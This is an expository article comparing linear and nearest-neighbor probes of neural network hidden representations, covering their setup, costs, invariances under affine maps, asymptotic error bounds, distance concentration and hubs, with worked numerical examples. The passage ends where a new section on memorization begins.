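# Nearest-Neighbor Probes and Linear Probes: What Each Shows about Hidden Representations

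## What are linear and nearest-neighbor probes?

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers apply to a neural network's internal activations to find out how well a label can be predicted from them. The network's own parameters stay fixed. A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labeled examples. A nearest-neighbor probe (kNN in most papers) finds the k labeled examples whose activations are closest to those of a new input and predicts the input's label by a vote over their labels, without fitting any weights. Both are standard tools for evaluating networks trained on unlabeled data and for studying the middle layers of image and language models.

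Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next layer. The list of activations that a layer produces for a given input is the input's hidden representation at that layer, and the entries are its features. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns every picture into 2,048 features just before its final classification step.

A person can't tell what such a list represents by looking at it, because the entries have no names and a property such as "contains a dog" may be spread over hundreds of them, each of which also varies with other things. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed both as a picture and as the raw hexadecimal code of the image file. The code contains more information than the printed picture, but only the picture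 lets a person recognize the lion at a glance.

The same gap exists inside a network. Information about the input cannot increase as it passes through the layers. If X affects Z only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another. The last layer therefore contains no more information about the lion than the pixels did, but a simple classifier does far better on the last layer than on the pixels. The layers have put the information into a form that the classifier can use more easily, and a probe tests for that form.

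### How a probing experiment runs

Here x is an input, z is its hidden representation at the chosen layer, and y is the label the probe predicts. This label can differ from the one the network learned to predict. For example, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, describes a network trained to judge the sentiment of a text and a probe that maps the network's hidden representations to parts of speech. Belinkov also stresses that the probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the probe's labeled data.

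The experimenter first freezes the network, so that training the probe does not change it, then runs every labeled input through it and stores z for reuse in every later run of the probe. Many networks produce a grid of vectors at each layer, one for each patch of an image or each word-piece of a text, and the experimenter has to reduce the grid to one vector. Calvo-González, Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, average over the grid before applying both probes. Another option is the class token, an extra vector that some transformers use to gather information from the entire input. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) uses the class token after the 18th block of an image generator and the patch average after the 20th, for all 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs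 in 1,000 classes.

Researchers then split the labeled data into three parts: one to fit the probe, one to choose its settings, and one, kept out of both steps, to score it. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) splits the labeled training images 80 to 20, with the same class proportions in each part, and keeps a separate test set. It also fits five linear probes per network from different random starting points, because the fitting itself adds some noise.

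Evaluation on ImageNet is often less strict. *Representation by Design in Generation*, for example, picks the learning rate and stopping point that give the highest accuracy on the validation images, then reports accuracy on those same images. With 50,000 images, this probably inflates the accuracy only slightly, but the result is not strictly held-out.

### The linear probe

For a representation with d features and a label with C possible classes, the linear probe computes

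p = softmax(Wz + b)

Here W is a table of weights with C rows and d columns, and b is a list of C offsets. Each class gets its own weighted sum of the features, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

Fitting the probe means choosing W and b to minimize

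L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | zᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

over the N training examples. The first term is the cross-entropy loss: it is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength λ the experimenter sets. It matters most when a flat boundary can divide the training classes without error. Without the penalty the loss then has no minimum at all, because larger weights in the same direction always lower it a little further. This is ordinary logistic regression, and the problem is convex, as Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, point out, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Some researchers fit a linear support vector machine instead, which also draws flat boundaries but uses a different loss.

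Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" for such classifiers on hidden layers, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, they fitted one probe after each of the sixteen residual blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. The probes' error rate in predicting the ImageNet class fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last, even though the training loss applies directly only to the final layer. Language researchers had the idea at about the same time. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

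### The nearest-neighbor probe

The nearest-neighbor probe needs a reference set, meaning labeled examples whose representations it keeps. For a new z it finds the k closest stored vectors. In the plain version each of them has one vote:

votes for class c = number of the k neighbors with label c

In the weighted version, closer neighbors count for more:

votes for class c = Σ exp(sᵢ / τ), over those of the k neighbors with label c

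The similarity sᵢ is usually cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature τ sets how fast a vote's weight falls with distance. When τ is very small, the nearest example alone decides the result, and when τ is very large, the votes count almost equally, as in the plain vote. With the common value of 0.07, *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019) puts the vote of a very close neighbor at about six times that of one 30 degrees away, and the formula gives 6.8 times for a perfect match. The choice of k still matters with weighted votes. If some classes have many more examples than others, a large k fills the neighborhood with examples from those classes, which can then outvote closer neighbors. The paper uses k = 50 for this reason.

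Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges devised the nearest-neighbor rule in 1951, and Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published the classic analysis of it in 1967. Its use as a test of self-supervised features began with *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018). Wu and colleagues trained a network to tell each ImageNet picture from every other, without class labels, by mapping each one to a point on a sphere in 128 dimensions. Earlier work had judged such features with linear classifiers, but Wu and colleagues objected that there was no reason to expect classes the network had never seen to be linearly separable. Their training loss already used similarities between stored vectors, so a vote among neighbors tested the features with the same measure used to train them. They set k = 200 and τ = 0.07, and *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization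 for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses both values.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two features, and we have six labeled images. The three cat images have the representations (3, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the three dog images have (2, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 3). A new image has the representation (2, 1.5).

Fitting the linear probe to the six images with λ = 0.13 gives, after rounding, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 for "cat", −0.5 and 0.5 for "dog", and offsets of zero. The weights are symmetric because swapping the two features turns the cats into the dogs. The new image's logit for "cat" is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, and its logit for "dog" is −0.25. Softmax turns these into probabilities of e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25) = 0.62 for "cat" and 0.38 for "dog". The boundary is the diagonal where the two features are equal, and the new image lies slightly on the cats' side of it.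 A weaker penalty would give larger weights and a higher probability for "cat", but the boundary would stay the same.

The nearest-neighbor probe keeps the six points as they are. With k = 5, cosine similarity and τ = 0.07, it finds these neighbors:

| Stored example | Label | Similarity to (2, 1.5) | Weight, with the nearest set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | cat | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| (2, 1) | cat | 0.984 | 0.81 |
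| (3, 1) | cat | 0.949 | 0.49 |
| (2, 3) | dog | 0.943 | 0.45 |
| (1, 2) | dog | 0.894 | 0.23 |

The plain vote is three to two for "cat". The weighted vote is 2.30 to 0.68, or 77% for "cat". With k = 6 the plain vote would be a tie, while the weighted vote would still give "cat" 75%. Both probes assign the same label here, but they can disagree when the classes form shapes that suit only one of the rules.

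### Settings and costs

Fitting a linear probe requires choosing a penalty or a learning rate, and often both. One method is to run a standard solver on stored features until it converges. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) does this with at most 1,000 iterations and a fixed penalty, after standardizing every feature to mean zero and variance one. Another method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps on small batches of data. The step size, or learning rate, and the number of epochs (passes through the data) then need to be chosen carefully. Some experimenters try many learning rates. *Representation by Design in Generation* uses 27 in one of its layer and checkpoint comparisons and 29 in another.

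A nearest-neighbor probe requires choosing k, the distance measure and, in the weighted version, the temperature. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of satellite images, tries k = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 with both Euclidean and cosine distance, and picks the combination that does best on each dataset's validation images. Its neighbors vote with equal weight, so it needs no temperature. Having so few settings is much of the method's appeal. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced the self-supervised method DINO, added a nearest-neighbor probe to its tests because the accuracy of linear probes and fine-tuning varied widely with the learning rate. The nearest-neighbor probe had only k to tune, and k = 20 worked best in most runs.

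Preparing a nearest-neighbor probe takes one pass of the labeled data through the network. A linear probe also needs only one pass if it is trained on stored features. But many protocols, including DINO's, randomly crop and flip the images anew in each epoch, so the network has to process them again every time. Training for 90 epochs, which is usual on ImageNet, then takes 90 passes.

At prediction time, the linear probe has the advantage. It stores only W and b, a total of 129,000 numbers for 128 features and 1,000 classes, and no longer needs the training examples. The nearest-neighbor probe has to keep its whole reference set and search it for every new input. Wu and colleagues needed about 600 MB to store 128 features for each of 1.28 million images, and an exhaustive search took 20 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time. With the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, the same reference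 set would take up about 10 GB at 32-bit precision, compared with 8 MB for a linear probe.

Linear probes can also take a lot of storage in early layers, which have the most features. Alain and Bengio counted a few million features in the first layers of Inception v3, another image network, so a single probe would have taken several gigabytes, more than the network itself. They kept a random subset of the features there, and in ResNet-50 they averaged each channel over the image. They also reduced the number of features because a probe with so many weights may memorize its training labels, and its capacity to do so affects how to interpret a high score.

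### Probing and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also starts from a trained network and a set of labels, and it often uses the same kind of linear classifier, but it also continues to train the network. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) defines end-to-end fine-tuning as replacing the last layer with a linear classifier and then training all the parameters, so that the hidden representations can adapt to the new task.

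*A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) applies all three procedures to a ResNet-50. Its nearest-neighbor probe trains nothing and compares each validation image with the stored training images. Its linear probe trains one layer on top of the frozen network for 90 epochs. Its fine-tuning run trains that layer and the network together for 30 epochs, which changes the representations that self-supervised training produced. A high score after fine-tuning therefore shows that the network was a good starting point for the task, but not that the label could have been predicted from the original features, because the additional training may have created the features the classifier relies on.

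Probing differs from fine-tuning in that the encoder stays frozen, regardless of the size of the classifier on top. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* trains an "attentive probe" for some of its image and video tests. This probe puts a small attention layer before the linear classifier to learn which parts of the input to weigh most. It is much more complex than a weighted sum, but it is still a probe because the encoder does not change.

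## What must the geometry be like for each probe to succeed?

A linear probe succeeds when a flat boundary separates the classes, even if members of the same class are far apart. A nearest-neighbor probe succeeds when most inputs lie closest to examples of their own class, even if no flat boundary separates the classes. A representation can meet either condition without the other. The probes also differ in how far the features can be distorted before their predictions change.

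### Distortions that leave the predictions alone

Suppose someone applies the same affine map to every representation:

z′ = Az + c

A is an invertible matrix and c a fixed vector, so the map can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the cloud of points, and another affine map can always undo it. A linear probe with weights W and offsets b on the original features has an exact counterpart on the distorted ones, with W′ = WA⁻¹ and b′ = b − WA⁻¹c:

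W′z′ + b′ = WA⁻¹(Az + c) + b − WA⁻¹c = Wz + b

Both probes give every input the same logits, so they have the same cross-entropy loss. Every choice of W and b on either set of features has a matching choice on the other. If the loss has a minimum and no penalty term, the best probe on the distorted features therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the best probe on the original ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same fact inside a network, where multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of A cancels the distortion and leaves the output unchanged.

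A nearest-neighbor probe has no weights that could compensate for a change in the geometry. Under the same map, the Euclidean distance between two points becomes ‖A(z₁ − z₂)‖, because the shift c cancels. If A is a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling by a factor s, every distance changes by that factor and the order of the neighbors stays the same. Any other A stretches some directions more than others, which can reverse the order. For example, if one stored example is slightly nearer to the query in a direction that A stretches a lot, and another is slightly farther away in a direction that A stretches less, the second is nearer after the map. Rotation, reflection, translation and uniform scaling are therefore the only affine maps that are safe for every dataset. (With distance-weighted votes, uniform scaling is safe only if the temperature changes along with the distances.)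 *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) relies on this property to compare models. It measures how many neighbors each text has in common under two models, a score that rotations preserve and uneven stretching disrupts.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that the scale of a network's features is not arbitrary. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, the directions in which their representations vary most, and distances between examples depend mainly on those directions. On this view, a nearest-neighbor probe responds to a real and repeatable property of a trained network that an ideal linear probe, which is unaffected by scale, cannot detect.

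### Four points and a badly scaled feature

Suppose a layer has two features. The first determines the class, and the second is irrelevant to the class but has much larger values. The positive examples are at (1, 0) and (1, 100), and the negative ones are at (−1, 10) and (−1, 90). A new input has the representation (1, 12).

The flat boundary that lies farthest from all four examples is the line where the first feature equals zero. The query is on the positive side of it, so a linear probe with this boundary predicts "+". The neighbors give a different answer:

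| Stored example | Label | Distance from the query | Distance after dividing the second feature by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 12.0 | 0.12 |
| (1, 100) | + | 88.0 | 0.88 |
| (−1, 10) | − | 2.8 | 2.00 |
| (−1, 90) | − | 78.0 | 2.15 |

The nearest-neighbor probe predicts "−" with k = 1 and also with k = 3, by two votes to one. Dividing the second feature by 100 corrects both predictions without moving the linear boundary. Standardizing the two features would have much the same effect, because the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second about 45.

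We cannot tell from the four examples alone which feature matters. The positive examples also have the outermost values of the second feature, and a value of 12 is closer to those of the negative examples. A linear probe cannot use this pattern, because no single threshold separates the two ends of a range from its middle. A nearest-neighbor probe can, and does here because of the second feature's scale. If that pattern had been the real one, dividing the second feature by 100 would have made a correct vote wrong. Rescaling helps a nearest-neighbor probe only when it shrinks features that have little to do with the label, and standardization is a guess that all features matter about equally.

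### When the linear probe depends on scale too

The argument for the linear probe assumed a loss without a penalty. With a penalty on ‖W‖², the same logits usually incur different penalties on the two versions of the features, because the counterpart weights WA⁻¹ usually have a different norm from W. In the example, suppose the first feature is 100 times smaller, so that the classes sit at 0.01 and −0.01. The same logits now require a weight 100 times larger, which makes the penalty on it 10,000 times larger. With λ = 0.01, the query's predicted probability of being positive is 97% for a linear probe on the original features and 50.1% for one on the shrunken features. The predicted label is still right, but only because no other feature outweighs the first. In a real layer, hundreds of larger and less relevant features might.

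Rotations, reflections and shifts do not change the penalty if it excludes the offsets b. Uniform scaling has the same effect as changing λ, which tuning can correct. So a linear probe with a well-tuned penalty is unaffected by exactly the same affine maps as a Euclidean nearest-neighbor probe. Unlike an unpenalized linear probe, it can be affected by uneven stretching. Its boundary can still be far from the nearest-neighbor probe's boundary.

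*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares two representations under ridge regression, a linear probe that minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The representations span the same space and have the same total variance, but one spreads it evenly over all directions and the other unevenly. The paper proves that for any positive penalty, there is a label for which the uneven version gives higher bias. This happens because ridge regression multiplies the fitted effect of a direction with variance v by v/(v + λ), where λ is the penalty strength. With λ = 0.01, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its effect, and one with variance 0.0001 keeps 1%. The proof covers the worst case, and a label that depends on the high-variance directions would be predicted better from the uneven version. The paper also shows that without a penalty, uneven variance makes the fitted weights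 less stable. The two versions still give the same predictions in that case, because they span the same space.

Stopping the fit early has a similar effect to a penalty. Gradient descent fits the directions with the largest variance first. For squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction with variance v by about 1 − ηv, where η is proportional to the learning rate. The rate must be small enough to keep the largest-variance direction stable, so a direction with 1/10,000 of that variance needs about 10,000 times as many steps. A probe trained for a fixed number of epochs may stop before fitting that direction.

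When a flat boundary can divide the training examples without error, the loss without a penalty has no minimum, so there is no best probe for the invariance to apply to. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that under gradient descent the weights then grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the closest training examples. This distance is Euclidean, so stretching the features can change which boundary is farthest. Convergence is very slow, with the gap shrinking only as 1/log t after t steps, and other optimizers such as Adam can approach a different boundary.

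Separable training data are common. When the features far outnumber the examples, the training data are separable with high probability, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes. A few hundred labeled examples from a layer with 2,048 features are probably separable. Linear probes are therefore approximately invariant when the fit has converged, the penalty is weak, and labels are plentiful, but many of the probes that people run are not.

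### What cosine similarity changes

Cosine similarity produces the same neighbors as Euclidean distance between vectors that have first been scaled to length one. For two such vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so the smallest distance goes with the largest similarity. Because this scaling treats each vector separately, the neighbors stay the same even if someone multiplies every representation by a different positive number. Rotations and reflections are harmless too.

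Cosine similarity can change when all the points are shifted together, because it measures angles from the origin. In the four-point example, it happens to give the right answer, since the positive example (1, 100) is 4.2 degrees from the query and the closest negative one, (−1, 90), is 5.4 degrees away. Adding 10 to the first feature of every point leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it moves the query to (11, 12) and the negative example (−1, 10) to (9, 10). These two points are half a degree apart, and the prediction becomes "−".

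Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it loses useful information when length is related to the label. For example, a linear probe could separate (1, 1) from (5, 5) with a single threshold, but cosine similarity can't distinguish them because they point in the same direction. This is a reason to choose the distance measure using validation data, as *Less Is More* does.

### Four clusters that no line can divide

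The nearest-neighbor probe has the advantage when a class consists of several separate groups. For example, four tight clusters of equal size could be centered at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with each cluster labeled by the product of the signs of its center's coordinates. The clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive, and the other two are negative. Each point's nearest neighbor is in the same cluster and has the same label, so the probe always predicts correctly.

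A linear probe with two classes predicts "+" wherever w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b is above zero. To get the two positive clusters right, it would need

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

and adding these gives b > 0. For the negative clusters it would need

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

which gives b < 0. No line can do both. Three clusters out of four is possible: the line z₁ + z₂ = 1 has (1, 1) on one side and the rest on the other, so only (−1, −1) gets the wrong label. Logistic regression would not find even that line, because it minimizes the loss and does not maximize accuracy. The arrangement is symmetric, so the loss is lowest when both weights are zero, and the probe gives every point a probability of 50%.

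Adding a third feature equal to z₁z₂ would let a linear probe separate the classes. The next layer of a network could compute a similar feature, and the linear probe's accuracy would then jump. More labels would not help, and neither would rescaling, because a linear probe on an affine map of the features is still a linear probe on the original features.

Whether the nearest-neighbor probe succeeds in this example depends on how the features are scaled. If each cluster extends about 0.1 in every direction, dividing the second feature by 100 leaves the clusters at (1, 1) and (1, −1) only 0.02 apart, while each is still about 0.1 wide along the first feature. Points in different clusters are then almost as close together as points in the same cluster, so the nearest neighbor often has the wrong label.

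### With unlimited labels

The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could reach from the given features. It is zero if the features determine the label, and higher if inputs with different labels can have the same representation. Cover and Hart proved that, as the reference set grows, the error of a single-nearest-neighbor classifier approaches a limit of at most twice the Bayes error.

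With enough stored examples, the nearest one is practically at the same point as the query, so its label is like a second draw from the same probabilities. If 90% of inputs at some point are positive, the best possible classifier predicts "+" there and errs 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbor probe errs whenever the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. For a positive share η, its error is 2η(1 − η), which is never more than twice the best classifier's error, the smaller of η and 1 − η.

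The bound also works in reverse, as a way to estimate the Bayes error from the neighbors. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, write it out for C classes:

R₁ ≥ R* ≥ R₁ / (1 + √(1 − C·R₁/(C − 1)))

If the single nearest neighbor has a limiting error R₁ of 30% on 1,000 classes, the Bayes error R* lies between 16% and 30%. Actual reference sets are finite, and the error measured with them is usually above the limit, so the lower end of the range can be too high.

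Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the error of a vote over k neighbors approaches the Bayes error as the number of stored examples, n, grows, provided that k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Increasing k averages out randomness in individual labels, while shrinking k/n keeps the neighbors close to the query. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies both conditions. With a million examples, k is 1,000, or 0.1% of them.

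Linear probes have no such guarantee. On the four clusters, the Bayes error is zero, but a linear probe's error never falls below 25%, however many labels it has. With unlimited labels, scale also stops mattering to a nearest-neighbor probe, because rescaling is an invertible map and does not change the Bayes error. In the example with the badly scaled feature, suppose 100 positive examples lie at random positions between 0 and 100 along the second feature. The chance that none of them is within 2 of the query is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 2%, and no negative example can be closer than 2. Bad scaling therefore raises the number of labels a nearest-neighbor probe needs, but with two features the increase is modest.

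### With a finite reference set

How quickly the neighbors approach the limit depends on the representation. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, derive a bound for two classes and features of limited range. Up to constant factors, which are written here as a₁, a₂ and a₃, it is

expected error − R* ≤ a₁/√k + a₂·L·(k/n)^(1/d) + a₃·ℓ^(1/4)

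R* is now the Bayes error of the original inputs, and d is the number of features. L and ℓ describe a function g that predicts the probability of the positive class from the features. L is g's Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply g can change, and ℓ is the mean squared difference between g's prediction and the true probability.

The 1/√k term is the noise from voting among few neighbors. The term with L reflects how far away those neighbors are. The k nearest of n examples typically lie within a radius proportional to (k/n)^(1/d), and the class probability predicted by g can change by at most L times that radius. Raising k lowers the noise but widens the neighborhood. The loss term covers whatever g fails to predict, including information about the label that the network has discarded, and it doesn't shrink with more labels. With unlimited data it would therefore be safer to work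 on the raw inputs, as Rimanic and colleagues point out.

Here g is a linear probe, g(z) = σ(w·z), where the sigmoid σ turns a logit into a probability. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, and w·z changes by at most ‖w‖ times the distance moved, so L can be ‖w‖/4. If the weights are small, the class probability changes slowly through the space, so nearby points tend to have the same label. A probe that needs large weights is separating classes that lie close together, and a point's neighbors can easily come from the wrong class. If linear probes do equally well on two representations, nearest-neighbor probes should do better on the one whose linear probe has the smaller weight norm.

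That comparison requires a common scale. If all features are multiplied by 10, distances become ten times larger, and a linear probe makes the same predictions with weights one-tenth as large. The product of norm and distance stays the same, and so do the neighbors. In the bound, the constant a₂ grows with the spread of the features and makes up for the smaller L. The norm can therefore be interpreted only relative to that spread, and Rimanic and colleagues rescale every feature to lie between −1 and 1 before fitting the probe. This correction is rough because the greatest possible distance within that range is 2√d, which grows with the number of features, d. The norm also depends on the penalty and, for separable data, on how long training ran.

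The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for most networks. With k = 10 and a million examples, (k/n)^(1/d) is 0.003 for two features, 0.32 for ten and 0.91 for 128. Halving the last figure would take 2¹²⁸ times as many examples. The bound may still rank representations correctly. Rimanic and colleagues tested this with 30 feature transformations on three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and three text datasets (IMDB, SST2 and Yelp). The transformations ranged from principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of largest variance, to the features of pretrained networks. For each transformation, they compared the error of a nearest-neighbor probe with k = 1 to the linear probe's test mean squared error and to its weight norm.

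On images, the linear probe's squared error predicted the nearest-neighbor error very well, and the norm added little. On text, the squared error alone predicted several important cases poorly. Adding the norm improved the correlation considerably, and among the best representations with similar squared errors, those with smaller norms had lower nearest-neighbor errors. On Yelp, several representations had similar logistic-regression accuracy but noticeably different nearest-neighbor accuracy, so a linear score alone could not have distinguished them. The improvement from the norm is somewhat overstated, because Rimanic and colleagues fitted the combination of squared error and norm to the same points on which they measured the correlation, and adding a second variable can never lower a correlation obtained this way. The Yelp results also covered only seven representations.

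Their results also include a case of rescaling in practice. One text representation simply counts the words in each document. A common variant, TF-IDF, multiplies each count by a number that is larger for rarer words, which stretches the space unevenly. On the film reviews in IMDB, the lowest nearest-neighbor error fell from 33.4% to 24.3% with this change, and on SST2 it fell from 34.9% to 24.9%. (The software library they used also scales each document to length one by default, so the reweighting may not deserve all the credit.)

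### More features help the linear probe for longer

Rimanic and colleagues found almost no relation across representations between the number of features, d, and the nearest-neighbor error, although the exponent 1/d in the bound suggests that error should increase with d. On CIFAR-10, the 3,072 raw pixel values gave an error of 64.6% at the best k, and the 1,792 features of the network EfficientNet-B4 gave 8.5%. But on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the 784 raw pixels gave 2.9% and EfficientNet-B4 gave 74.5%.

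A cleaner test varies the number of features and changes as little else as possible. Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, did this on CIFAR-10. Their method represents small patches of an image without a deep network. It first compares each patch with 8,192 stored patches and then projects the result onto a chosen number of directions, starting with those in which patches from the same image differ least. The image's representation combines the patch vectors from many positions, so it is much longer than the patch dimension in this table:

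| Dimensions per patch | Nearest-neighbor accuracy | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74.7% | 69.0% |
| 210 | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| 350 | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| 500 | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| 1,600 | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| 3,200 | 77.9% | 81.0% |
| 8,192 | 75.2% | 80.4% |

The nearest-neighbor probe beats the linear probe by nearly six points at 50 dimensions but trails it by five at 8,192, so either probe can come out ahead on this method, depending on the dimension chosen.

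The linear probe improves with extra directions because each one gives another way to adjust the boundary, and fitting can set the weights of useless ones near zero. Its slight decline after 3,200 directions probably comes from estimating so many weights from 50,000 images. The nearest-neighbor probe has no such fitted weights, so every direction counts in its similarity. With all 8,192 directions, the projection reduces to whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, so directions that vary erratically within an image count as much as the stable ones.

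The choice of directions can matter more than their number. When Chen and colleagues replaced their projection with principal component analysis and kept 500 directions, nearest-neighbor accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.9%.

### Why distances lose their contrast

Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences over all features, so irrelevant features can outweigh a relevant one if there are many of them. Suppose a layer has 2,048 independent, normally distributed features with a variance of one, and two classes differ in only one of them, by six standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the classes on that feature classifies 99.9% of examples correctly, and a linear probe can find it given enough labels.

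A typical query's squared distance to examples of its own class averages about 4,096, with a standard deviation of 111. The average for the other class is only 36 higher, so a random example of the query's own class is closer than a random one from the other class just 59% of the time. With 1,000 stored examples per class, the single nearest one has the right label roughly three times out of four. A vote over many neighbors averages out much of this noise, which is one reason to use a larger k. With ten features instead of 2,048, the standard deviation would be about 8, and the same gap of 36 would make nearly every vote correct.

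The general effect is called distance concentration. For d independent features with equal variance, the mean squared distance grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. The standard deviation is 39% of the mean with ten features and 2.7% with 2,048, so in the larger space all stored examples are at almost the same distance from the query. Being nearest to the query is then only weak evidence of sharing its class, unless the difference between classes also grows with the number of features.

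Distances usually concentrate less in trained networks because their features are correlated. If most of the variance lies in 50 directions, distances concentrate about as much as they would with 50 features, even if the layer has 2,048. Whitening raises this effective number of dimensions, and standardization may too, so both can harm a nearest-neighbor probe while correcting a real problem of scale.

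### Hubs

Some points become neighbors of very many others in high-dimensional data, and these are called hubs. A stored example v has an average squared distance to the queries of

E‖q − v‖² = E‖q‖² + ‖v‖²

if the queries q are centered on zero. Examples near the center, where ‖v‖ is small, are therefore closer to everything.

In low dimensions this hardly matters, because a point must be close to another to be its nearest neighbor. A point can be the nearest neighbor of at most two others on a line and at most six in a plane, but this limit rises rapidly with dimension. When distances are nearly equal, being slightly closer on average is enough to put the same example in many neighbor lists.

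With 10,000 stored examples, 2,048 independent features and k = 20, an example appears in 0.2% of the nearest-neighbor lists on average. An example whose squared length is two standard deviations below average appears in nearly 2% of the lists, while one that is two standard deviations above average appears in about one in a million. A large part of the reference set therefore has almost no effect on the votes. If a hub, an example that appears in many lists, has the wrong label or comes from an untypical part of its class, it distorts the votes for many queries.

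Cosine similarity removes this source of hubs by ignoring differences in length, but a nonzero mean can also produce hubs. If the queries, scaled to length one, have a nonzero mean m, then the average similarity of a stored unit vector v to the queries is v·m. Stored examples that point in the same direction as m are therefore close to the queries on average. Subtracting the mean before computing similarities reduces the problem.

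### Is there a best geometry for both?

Balestriero and LeCun asked how a network should distribute its representations when no one yet knows which labels a probe will predict. Their answer for both probes is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same normal distribution in every direction. For linear probes, the argument is the one about uneven variance. For nearest-neighbor probes, they analyze a version that averages the labels of all examples within a fixed radius. Its bias grows when the density of examples changes steeply, because more of the neighbors lie on the denser side of the query. Among distributions with a fixed total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimizes this bias.

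In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) object that a Gaussian still has a dense center, which skews every neighborhood toward it. They prove that for any smooth density covering the entire space, including a Gaussian, the main part of the nearest-neighbor probe's bias is unbounded in the worst case over smooth targets. On a closed surface such as a sphere, a uniform distribution minimizes this part of the worst-case bias, because no side of a query is denser than another. A uniform distribution on the sphere is also optimal for ridge regression.

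The experiments, which compared networks trained toward each of the two distributions, support this only in part. On a texture-matching task that depends directly on neighbors, the spherical version raised mean average precision from 0.855 to 0.918. On ImageNet, the two versions had the same nearest-neighbor accuracy, 50.4%, and the spherical version was ahead only on the linear probe, by 1.8 points, where the theory predicted no particular advantage. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a smaller network, the Gaussian version scored higher on both probes. One possible reason is that the training shaped the output of a small additional network, while the probes used the layer before that network.

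Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, raise the more basic problem that strict isotropy rules out clusters, which conflicts with linear classification. The two positions are compatible, because an even spread is safer when the labels are unknown, and clusters help once the labels are known. If each class forms one tight cluster, far from the others, a nearest-neighbor probe succeeds. A linear probe also succeeds if the cluster centers span enough dimensions. It failed on the four clusters above because they all lay in one plane. If a third feature moves one of them out of that plane, a flat boundary can separate any grouping of the four. In general, C cluster centers need C − 1 dimensions for this. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet need 999, and the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048.

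## Does a high score come from the representation or from the probe?

A probe's accuracy depends both on how a layer arranges the examples and on how much the probe can learn from the labels. With enough labeled data, a large classifier can learn a task from almost any features that still determine the answer, even raw pixels. Its high score is then weak evidence that the layer made the task easier to learn. This problem grows with the probe's capacity, which is the number of different labelings it can fit, including meaningless ones.

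The nearest-neighbor probe can have more capacity than any linear probe, even though nothing in it is trained, so a high score may still come from the probe rather than the representation.

### Memorizing without training

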